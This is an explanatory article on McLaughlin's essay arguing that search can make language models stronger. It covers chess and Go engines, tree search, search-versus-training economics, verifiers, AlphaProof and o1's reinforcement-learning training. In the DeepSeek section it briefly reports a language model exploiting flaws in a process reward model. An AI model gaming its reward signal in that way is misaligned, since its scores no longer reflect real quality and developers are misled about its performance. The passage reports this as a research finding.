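# Aidan McLaughlin's "AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson" and the case for search in language models

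## What is search in a chess or Go program, and what does it add to a trained network?

In his June 2024 essay "AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson", Aidan McLaughlin applies an argument from chess to language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. He had worked on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that volunteers train with donated computing time. He argues that letting language models "search", by which he means think for longer, could bring superhuman AI sooner than building larger models would. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that thinks for longer before answering. Two months later McLaughlin wrote that o1 had proved his prediction right but was not the breakthrough he had hoped for.

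In board games, search means using computation during play to explore and compare possible moves before choosing one. A program can also play without search by passing the position through a trained neural network once and choosing the move the network rates highest. Researchers can run the same network with and without search and measure the difference, which makes games a good place to see how much search adds.

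A search can be guided by a policy and a value function. The policy gives every legal move a probability, with higher probabilities for moves that are likely to be good. The value function estimates how good a position is, often on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A tree search uses these estimates to explore the positions that could follow from the current one. The current position is the root of the tree, and each legal move leads to a new position with branches of its own. The program evaluates positions further down the tree and passes the results back up to choose a move at the root. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are some 810,000 ways to play the next four moves (two by each side) and 729 million ways to play the next six. The program can't examine every possibility, so its designer has to decide which branches to skip and how much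 effort to spend on each remaining position.

### Two designs for chess

Stockfish, for many years the standard strong chess program, does very little computation on each position but examines a great many positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that won the 2016 computer championship. That version scored a position by adding up features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a tuned weight. Its search then applied minimax, which takes the branch with the highest value on the program's turns and assumes the opponent will choose the branch that is worst for the program.

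Alpha-beta pruning makes minimax practical by skipping positions that cannot change the result. Suppose the program has established that one move keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and finds that the first reply it examines wins the opponent a rook. It can reject the second move without examining any other reply, because this one already makes the move worse than the first. Pruning skips the most positions when the program examines the best moves first, so Stockfish runs a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. Stockfish also prunes by rules of thumb that can go wrong, such as assuming that passing the turn would be worse than making a move.

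Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in the same paper. One large neural network supplies both the policy and the value, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses them to explore far fewer positions. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that judged a position by playing sample games from it to the end. According to the Leela developers' *Technical Explanation of Leela Chess Zero*, the network now estimates the result of such a game.

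Silver and colleagues measured AlphaZero searching 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searching 70 million. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gives 60,000 and 60 million. Leela was slower still, searching about 22,000 positions a second from the opening position on the server used for one championship season. AlphaZero nevertheless beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6. It also came out ahead when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

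Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of the positions in a branch, while minimax scores the branch by just one of them. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging tends to cancel a neural network's occasional large errors, whereas minimax carries the largest ones up to the root.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the program. According to their post *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, ordinary processors can run the network efficiently because a typical move requires updating only part of it. They reported that the first release with the network would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. Stockfish now differs from Leela, its championship rival in McLaughlin's essay, in that its network needs much less computation per run and the program runs it far more often.

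### How the tree search chooses where to look

Each step of Leela's search starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position once, producing a value for it and a probability for each possible next move. The program then works back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new value in each move's average. When time runs out, it plays the move at the root with the most visits, because a high average over two or three visits may be due to chance, whereas a high count means that the move continued to look good as the search examined it repeatedly.

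At every branching point on the way down, the program follows the move with the highest score under this rule, which Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* sets out:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far through the move. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy gave it before any search. The search has tried this move n times, and all the moves available at that point N times in total. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

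Suppose c = 1 and there are two candidate moves, each with one visit. Move A has a prior of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, and move B has a prior of 0.3 and a value of 0.6. N is 2, so √N is about 1.414.

- A: 0.1 + 0.7 × 1.414 / 2 ≈ 0.595
- B: 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.414 / 2 ≈ 0.812

The next visit goes to B, although the policy gave it less than half the probability of A. What follows depends on what that visit turns up. If it uncovers a strong reply for the opponent and returns −0.6, B's average falls to 0 and its score to about 0.17. A's score meanwhile rises to about 0.71, because N has grown and A's own count has not, and the search goes back to A. If B keeps returning 0.6, it receives two visits in a row, and then A overtakes it by 0.80 to 0.75 and gets another look. (Leela's documentation counts N slightly differently, as visits to the parent position. That would make the opening scores about 0.71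 and 0.86 and leave the choice the same.)

Lc0 reproduces a printout from Leela that shows how the rule distributed about 830 visits at the start of a game. The policy gave 10% to advancing the king's pawn two squares and 2.8% to the dubious advance of the pawn on the king's knight file. The search made about 15% of its visits to the first move and 1.3% to the second. It strengthened the network's preference for the first move over the second without any new training.

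### What search added to the same network

The cleanest measurement of what search adds comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament that included the program both with and without search. The full program, which searched for five seconds a move, had an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which played the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

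That gap of 2,130 points is more than ten 200-point steps. If odds of three to one multiply at each step, the gap amounts to odds of over 100,000 to one, though an extrapolation that long is unreliable. Comparisons with earlier programs are easier to interpret. The raw network was rated within 90 points of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. The raw network was almost 700 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, in 2016, but with search it was more than 1,400 points above that version.

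In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues ran a chess tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela. One version used only the policy, one used only the value function, and one used a search of 400 steps, or simulations.

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
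| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. These gains are smaller than the figure for Go, but the two are hard to compare because frequent draws compress the ratings of strong chess players and 400 simulations is a small budget. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 for each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds. The table also shows a better-trained network making up for nearly all of the missing search. Leela's value function alone, which only compares the positions one move ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with its 400 simulations.

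### Search as a teacher

The search described so far happens during play. It uses inference compute, the computation a trained system does while answering, and the program must search again at every move. AlphaGo Zero also searched during training, and the benefit of that search lasted.

Training began with a network of random weights that played against itself. At each move the program ran a full tree search and chose according to the visit counts. It stored the position, the share of visits that each move had received, and eventually the winner of the game. The developers then adjusted the network to reduce an error with two main parts:

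(z − v)² − π · log p

Here v is the network's predicted result and z the actual one, so the first part trains the value function. The second part trains the policy by pulling its probabilities p towards the visit shares π that the search produced. A further term discourages very large weights. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw policy does, so the network can improve by training on the search's output. DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming "its own teacher". The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better moves for the network to train on.

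This is reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. Here it produced a stronger player than imitation did. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The raw network's 3,055 points were therefore also a product of search, stored in the weights, and searching during play added another 2,130.

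A network trained to predict a search's results may still play worse than the search. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, which took about 8,864 days of computing on a single-processor basis, and trained networks to predict the results. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people without explicit search. In the tournament, it was rated 2,299, while the Stockfish setting used to produce its training data was rated 2,711. They could not close that gap, and suspected that doing so might depend more on a different network design than on a larger network.

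### The bitter lesson and scaling laws

McLaughlin's title refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later it stops helping and even gets in the way, and a cruder method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with self-play learning as well as search, and Sutton found similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

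Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation grows. It does not rank them or say how a developer should divide a budget between them. Massive search made the difference in its chess example, the 1997 defeat of Kasparov, but the winning program still evaluated positions with features that human experts had designed. AlphaZero was the first chess program to surpass the best of its rivals without human knowledge beyond the rules.

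Language models in mid-2024 owed their progress mostly to learning. Measured patterns called scaling laws had shown that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. Developers could therefore forecast much of the improvement from a larger training run, and they treated larger runs, more than letting a model think longer about each question, as the main way to improve models.

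## What does the essay argue, and does the chess evidence support it?

McLaughlin worked on Leela anonymously from 2018 to 2020, running benchmarks and studying its network design. He later led the Topology Research Corporation, which runs an investment fund themed around artificial general intelligence. He now researches reinforcement learning at OpenAI, where he has helped train several GPT-5 models.

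McLaughlin opens the essay by asking whether AI research could be automated today, whether a cure for cancer could come without waiting for the giant computing clusters of 2030, and whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might already be within reach. These hopes depend on giving language models search, which "might upend Scaling Laws and change AI's trajectory".

Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, displaced Stockfish as the top engine in 2019. McLaughlin and others on the Leela team had noticed in 2018 that larger networks consistently beat smaller ones "position-for-position" and seemed to look several moves ahead without any search. So in 2020 the team rushed to train bigger networks, using computing power from corporate donors and friends' graphics cards. The largest was ready just before the championship, but Leela lost. McLaughlin's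 explanation is that "Stockfish had better search."

To get from there to language models, the argument needs four premises:

1. Search greatly increased the strength of game-playing programs.
2. Language models lack anything comparable.
3. Developers can add it to them.
4. Computation spent on answering can stand in for computation spent on training.

Games can test the claims about playing strength and about search substituting for training. They provide little evidence about whether search can work in language, where judging a half-finished answer is much harder than judging a chess position.

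Comparisons of the same network with and without search support the first premise for board games. McLaughlin also uses Leela's defeat to argue that a program with better search can beat one with a better network, but the record supports this less clearly.

### The championship finals

The contest in the essay is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), widely regarded as the unofficial world championship for chess programs. Each season ends with a 100-game final between the two best entrants. Most games are draws, so the last column of the table counts only games with a winner.

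| Season | Ended | Winner | Runner-up | Score | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 10–9 |
| 15 | May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 14–7 |
| 16 | October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | 14–5 |
| 17 | April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 17–12 |
| 18 | July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 23–16 |
| 19 | October 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 18–9 |

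Stockfish regained the title twice. It first did so in October 2019 by beating AllieStein, another program built on a neural network, after Leela finished third and missed the final. Leela won the title back the following spring. McLaughlin's account of a defeat in 2020 fits either of the last two finals. It matters which one he means because Stockfish's developers adopted their small neural network, known as NNUE, between those two finals, in August 2020.

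The July final is the better evidence for his diagnosis. Stockfish still scored positions with human-designed features, yet it beat a program with a far more sophisticated evaluation. Its enormous search is the natural explanation. But the margin was small enough that two equally strong programs would produce a split at least as lopsided as 23–16 about a third of the time. The developers also kept improving both programs between seasons, so even a real change in strength may not have come from search.

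Stockfish's search algorithms had always been clever, as *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out, yet in 2019 its ability to examine billions of positions didn't matter. Because Stockfish already had good search when it lost, good search can't by itself explain why it later won.

By the October 2020 final Stockfish had NNUE, and learning deserves much of the credit for its score of 54.5 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 31 Elo points. An informal test that summer put an early NNUE version 67 points ahead of the ordinary development version. Matches between two versions of the same program tend to exaggerate gains, but even half of that gain would cover the October lead. The advantage grew as the networks improved. When the developers removed the old hand-designed evaluation in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the neural one, although both had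 been used with the same kind of alpha-beta search.

In a sense, search still won, because NNUE is small enough to leave Stockfish's enormous search largely intact. McLaughlin's "position-for-position" comparison does not account for the extra time a larger network spends on each position, which means it examines fewer positions in the time available. Stockfish has won all of the championship's main events since adopting NNUE. Stockfish 14 also solved Plaskett's Puzzle, a notoriously difficult chess study, much more efficiently than Leela did, though that is a single position.

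The chess record supports the claim that a small learned evaluation with a very large search can beat a large learned evaluation with a smaller search. It gives less support to the idea that search alone brought Stockfish back. It is also an awkward basis for a general lesson about computation, because many of Stockfish's pruning rules depend on facts about chess. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* denies that Stockfish is an example of the general methods Sutton had in mind.

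### Do large networks look ahead on their own?

McLaughlin remarks that larger networks seemed to look ahead. If a network learns during training to consider future moves, then a larger training run gives it some of what search would otherwise provide, so less search may be needed.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested a later Leela network with 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They switched off the tree search and studied a single pass through the network. In one puzzle, White's only winning move sacrifices a knight on g6. Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

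To check, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example one with a piece added. They then replaced the original run's internal values for a single square with those from the altered run, and measured how far the correct move's probability fell. In the middle-to-late layers, doing this for the square of the player's next move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the square altered in the copy and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square reduced them by 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into about 37%. A probe, a small model trained to read information out of the network's internal values, also predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

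Jenner and colleagues found good evidence that a chess network can look ahead, but their puzzles were far from typical. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500, discarding those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. They also didn't measure look-ahead across networks of different sizes, so their result doesn't show that look-ahead emerges with scale, which McLaughlin's team believed in 2018.

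Looking ahead along one line of play also falls short of search, which compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela's network considers alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

A critic of the look-ahead result tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with exactly one winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. But it did better on long checkmates than on short ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player calculating move by move. Its estimated chance of winning was only about 40% in the mating problems it had "solved", against about 30% in those it had missed, whereas a player who had seen the checkmate would be nearly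 certain of winning. The critic concluded that the network mostly recognises patterns. One of the paper's authors replied that the problems may be so hard that the network often guessed the first move, but agreed it was quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

Look-ahead can also find the right move without the network playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 similarly filtered puzzles that the network solved. In the failures, the look-ahead machinery worked normally, but later layers overrode it, usually replacing a winning sacrifice or check with a quiet move. Shifting the network's internal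 values away from this bias toward safe moves recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

That finding helps McLaughlin's case more than it hurts it. Sandmann and colleagues found that in these puzzles, the tree search that Leela's policy learns from would put almost all of its weight on the correct move. The network had looked ahead and still got the move wrong, and an explicit search would have corrected it.

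### The price of search compared with training

In a companion note on the economics, "Search vs Training", McLaughlin grants that training larger models may be the more efficient use of computation in general. If every ChatGPT user wanted ten times more computation on every query, he writes, it might make sense for OpenAI to train a model ten times larger. He expects demand to grow in this way and calls it a Jevons paradox, after the observation that people may use more of a resource in total once it becomes cheaper. He defends search on the grounds that training a larger model is slow, while search can produce more intelligence in narrow domains right away.

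The note cites an observed ratio of 10 to 15 between training and search. The figure comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played each pair against each other 1,024 times. He used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, as a fixed reference point.

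All of these models searched 64 positions per move during training. Jones took snapshots of the models trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of the search during play from 1 position to 512. Larger searches made the same snapshot substantially stronger. Across snapshots with different amounts of training, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in the compute used during play with no loss of strength, until the search was down to a single position.

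The near-equal exchange surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation was that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions the program might encounter. But a developer pays for training once and for search at every move, so the choice between more training and more search depends on how often people use the system.

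Suppose a developer has a model that took 10^25 operations to train and could train a successor with ten times as many. The successor would answer each query with 10^15 operations. At Jones's ratio, the existing model can match the successor by using 15 times as many operations per query as the successor does.

- Extra training for the successor: 10^26 − 10^25 = 9 × 10^25 operations
- Extra cost of each query with search: 15 × 10^15 − 10^15 = 1.4 × 10^16 operations
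- Break-even point: (9 × 10^25) / (1.4 × 10^16) ≈ 6.4 billion queries

Search uses less total computation below about 6.4 billion queries. A research project that needed a million hard answers, the kind of use McLaughlin's opening questions describe, would use about 1/6,400 of the computation that the extra training would take. A chatbot with a billion users would pass the break-even point before each user had asked seven questions. McLaughlin suggests that storing answers for reuse, or letting a model keep learning from its searches, might bring the ratio closer to one to one. At that ratio, ten times the training would save only ten times the compute per query, and the break-even point would rise to 10 billion queries.

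The calculation depends on a ratio measured in a board game. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 operations, a hundred million times fewer than the model in the example. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, but those relate strength to training compute and network size, so they don't show how much training compute search can replace. Jones also found that, beyond some point, a larger search added little to a given snapshot's strength. A developer therefore can't assume that a weak model will match a much stronger one given enough search.

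Search seems to be a far better substitute for training in poker than in Hex. Noam Brown, who built poker programs that beat top professionals and later joined OpenAI, has said that letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as scaling up the model 100,000-fold. If Jones's ratio for Hex held over such a range, making up for 100,000 times less training would take about 760,000 times more search. The two figures are hard to compare, because the amount of computation in 20 seconds depends on the hardware and the program. But they give no reason to expect search to replace training at the same rate in every task, and both come from games with fixed rules and a definite winner, which most questions to a language model don't have.

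## Why is search harder in language than in chess, and what did o1 do instead?

Readers on Hacker News doubted that the lesson from chess would apply to language. *The Bitter-Er Lesson*, a summary of their thread, quotes a commenter called mxwsn, who argued that search is only as good as the value function guiding it. Mxwsn wrote that value functions are "incredibly domain-specific" and that there was little or no evidence that anyone could make one that worked in new domains. A network that evaluates chess positions, for example, can't evaluate a legal argument or an unfinished proof.

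Other commenters pointed to the number of branches. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically picks each one from a vocabulary of around 100,000. Four moves in chess make about 810,000 lines of play, while four tokens make 10^20 strings. The count exaggerates the problem, because a model gives nearly all of those strings a negligible probability, much as Leela's policy does with most legal moves. But many of the remaining choices rarely matter, such as whether a sentence continues with "the" or "a". An important choice, such as trying a proof by contradiction, may take a dozen tokens to write down. Branching at whole steps of reasoning would make more sense, but *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a step is hard to define in a long chain of reasoning.

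Commenters also doubted McLaughlin's proposal to use search for AI research itself. A chess program can list every legal move and learns the result when the game ends, but a researcher has no list of possible experiments, and testing one idea may take weeks of computing. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, used language models to automate some of the project's research. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), such models are already good at running experiments and tuning settings, but they struggle to choose the next question and to get out of dead ends.

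One commenter, skulk, objected that the search that produced the human brain took 13 billion years and far more computation than people will ever have. This objection is weaker because evolution had no policy or value function to guide it.

### Reasoning by constraints

*Reasoning is not search*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether search is a good model of reasoning even in chess. Its author describes winning an online game as Black after falling behind. At two points, the author worked out what the next move had to achieve and then looked for one that achieved it, comparing very few branches. At the first, two black pieces were aiming at a pawn in front of White's king, but White was about to block one of them with a bishop. Black needed a rook move that opened a line for another attacker and left White no time to block. Three rook moves came close, and the author chose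 the one that sacrificed the rook. A few moves later, Black needed to keep White's queen out of the defence, and only one square for the other rook would do that.

A commenter replied that alpha-beta pruning does much the same, because a program that examines good moves first can skip most of the tree. But with 30 moves per position and perfect ordering, alpha-beta still has to examine 1,799 of the 810,000 four-move lines, far more than a person would consider. The post's author answered that pruning relies on structure present in every chess game, while people find structure specific to the problem in front of them, which may be entirely new. A language model could in principle do this too, by writing down a constraint and using it in its later reasoning.

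### What a flawed verifier costs

Search depends heavily on judging answers well. If a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, twenty independent attempts have a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of including at least one right answer, and a perfect verifier will find it.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts those 100 and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer chosen at random is then right only about 53% of the time. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers but leaves that share unchanged.

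The problem is worse for harder questions. If the model is right 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts 10 right answers for every 99 wrong ones, so only 9% of the answers it accepts are right. Raising that share to 90% would take a verifier that accepted only about one wrong answer in 900. In the original example, adding a second check whose mistakes were independent of the first one's would raise the share from 53% to 92%. But two checks by the same model may well accept the same wrong answers.

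Choosing the highest-scoring answer can also backfire, because it favours answers whose quality the verifier overestimates. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a related effect in RL more generally, where search could make performance worse even when the program had a highly accurate model of its environment. Training several value functions and using the lowest estimate reduced overestimation, which mattered more than making the model or the value function more accurate.

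Majority voting needs no verifier. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer is selected. In an example from Stanford lecture slides (2026), voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems. The gains levelled off before 100 samples. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another, but fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

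OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, includes a test that shows how much a reliable judge helps. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and tested it on the problems from that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, with the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit using test cases and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection method. The contest's grader now identified the good programs, and the model could evidently write better ones than OpenAI's selection method could pick out.

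### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's method to language and described the failure in its paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into parts, then used Monte Carlo tree search with a value model to explore continuations. They planned to train both the language model and the value model on the results and repeat the process.

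The number of possible continuations grew exponentially, so DeepSeek's researchers limited how far the search could expand each node. This could trap the model in a line that was better than similar ones but not the best available. The search also relied on a value model at every step, and it was hard to train one that scored partial answers accurately. AlphaGo Zero's search had supplied better examples for it to learn from, but DeepSeek's couldn't do so reliably without a good value model. The researchers concluded that tree search could improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but they hadn't managed to make the model keep improving by learning from its own searches.

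DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Its researchers found no good general definition of a step. They had trouble telling whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling was too slow for the scale of training. The language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, and retraining the reward model to fix them took more resources.

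Others have had more success with parts of this approach. BestHub's *DeepSeek vs MCTS* reports that OmegaPRM, a Google method that used tree search to produce training data for a process reward model, raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 51% to 69%. Wang and colleagues trained a value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces to score the text at any token, so they didn't have to define a step. They then searched in blocks of text and took a weighted vote among the finished answers, which worked better than ordinary majority voting. So learned value functions can help with language, although neither result shows that one value function can work across very different subjects.

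### Where a machine can check the result

Some Hacker News commenters suggested using search for narrower problems such as theorem proving. In July 2024, a month after McLaughlin's essay, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which searches for proofs using a method derived from AlphaZero. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After each step, Lean also shows what remains to be proved, which gives the search something like a board position.

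A language model translated about a million mathematics problems into Lean to create training material for AlphaProof. AlphaProof's network then proposed proof steps and estimated how much work remained, while a tree search explored the alternatives. The network trained on each proof or disproof that Lean accepted, so it could then attempt harder problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing their combined score to 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof generated variations of the hardest problems and kept training on them during the contest.

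Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on problems where a program can score a proposed solution. The user supplies the scoring program and a starting program. Gemini models generate changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs each new version and stores it with its score. It then prompts the models with some of the best programs so far to get further changes. This is an evolutionary search, with no learned value function. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49.

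These successes fit mxwsn's objection. Both relied on a computer check for the final judgement, and most questions in law, medicine or business have no such check.

### How o1 learned to reason

OpenAI was already working on reasoning models about a year before McLaughlin published his essay. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that results from a project called RLSlow in mid-2023 first convinced the team it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

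OpenAI has not published o1's full training method. DeepSeek did publish one for R1-Zero, an experimental model it trained without human examples of reasoning, and that method produces the same kind of behaviour:

1. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results.
2. The model writes several complete chains of thought for each problem, each ending in an answer. R1-Zero wrote 16.
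3. A program rewards the correct answers. DeepSeek also rewarded the right format, with the same weight.
4. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful attempts less likely. The updated model then tries more problems.

DeepSeek compared each attempt with the others on the same question, using this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

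Suppose all 16 answers use the right format, so their format rewards are equal, and 4 are correct. Scoring correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gives an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the starting model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. A model that is right 10% of the time has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, but a model that is right 1% of the time has only a 15% chance.

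A chain of thought in which the model catches an error is more likely to end in a right answer, so training makes such checking more common even if nobody rewards it directly. As R1-Zero trained, its answers became longer and more accurate. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, described something similar at OpenAI. In remarks quoted in *o1: A Technical Primer*, he says the team had been working out how to enable such abilities when the model began "figuring [it] out on its own".

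In one of OpenAI's published examples, the model had to decode a message, given that "oyfjdnisdr" stood for "Think". It noticed that the coded word had twice as many letters, tried subtracting the position of one letter from another, and rejected the idea. After several other attempts, it found that averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters worked. O is the 15th letter and Y is the 25th, so their average is 20, which gives T. It made all these attempts one after another in the same text.

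### What OpenAI said and what others inferred

OpenAI said in its September 2024 announcement that it had used reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought. The model had learned to correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't say which answers earned a reward, and it didn't mention tree search. Pachocki has since written that the company optimises the outcome of the reasoning and has tried to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

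Outsiders had to guess at the rest. Nathan Lambert, who led the later stages of language-model training at the Allen Institute for AI, first thought that o1 searched while it answered. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published days after the release, he proposed that it wrote several candidates for each step and rated them. That would explain why o1 cost so much to use even though it was probably no larger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Lambert noted that an OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", but he suspected that this description was incomplete. By December he had changed his mind, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* describes o1 as writing one long chain of thought.

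*o1: A Technical Primer* sets out four ways OpenAI might have trained o1: training only on successful attempts, rewarding individual steps, using a search such as AlphaZero's to guide the attempts, or building examples in which a wrong line of reasoning leads to a correction. It reports a leading theory that o1 used no verifier when answering users. A commenter on the primer guessed that OpenAI had relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, since o1 had improved greatly at mathematics and code but barely at creative writing. R1 later showed that rewards for final answers were enough to produce this kind of reasoning, and Pachocki's account makes rewards for individual steps less likely, though neither settles exactly how OpenAI trained o1.

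### Is this search?

*AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson* defines search as "the ability to think for longer", and o1 certainly meets that definition. It also meets a stricter one, because it uses computation to try possible approaches and compare them. But it doesn't do a tree search. It keeps no separate record of each branch's value or number of visits, and its abandoned attempts stay in the text, where they can influence what it writes next. The primer calls this "implicit search".

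OpenAI could add an explicit search to o1 by sampling many answers to each problem and choosing among them. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Both methods compare finished answers, so neither requires judging a partial one.

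Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang for the Dwarkesh Podcast, pointed out that AlphaGo's tree search gives the network a better target at every move, whereas a language model that learns from final answers without tree search may get a single reward for more than 100,000 tokens. Training then reinforces the useless steps in a successful answer along with the useful ones.

Jang, however, doubts that AlphaGo's rule for choosing branches suits language. The rule depends on how often the search has tried each move, but a language model will almost never sample the same line of thought twice. The rule may also favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem. Jang thinks some form of looking ahead could still return, and that it suits mathematics, where a reasoner can back up and compare paths, better than a business negotiation.

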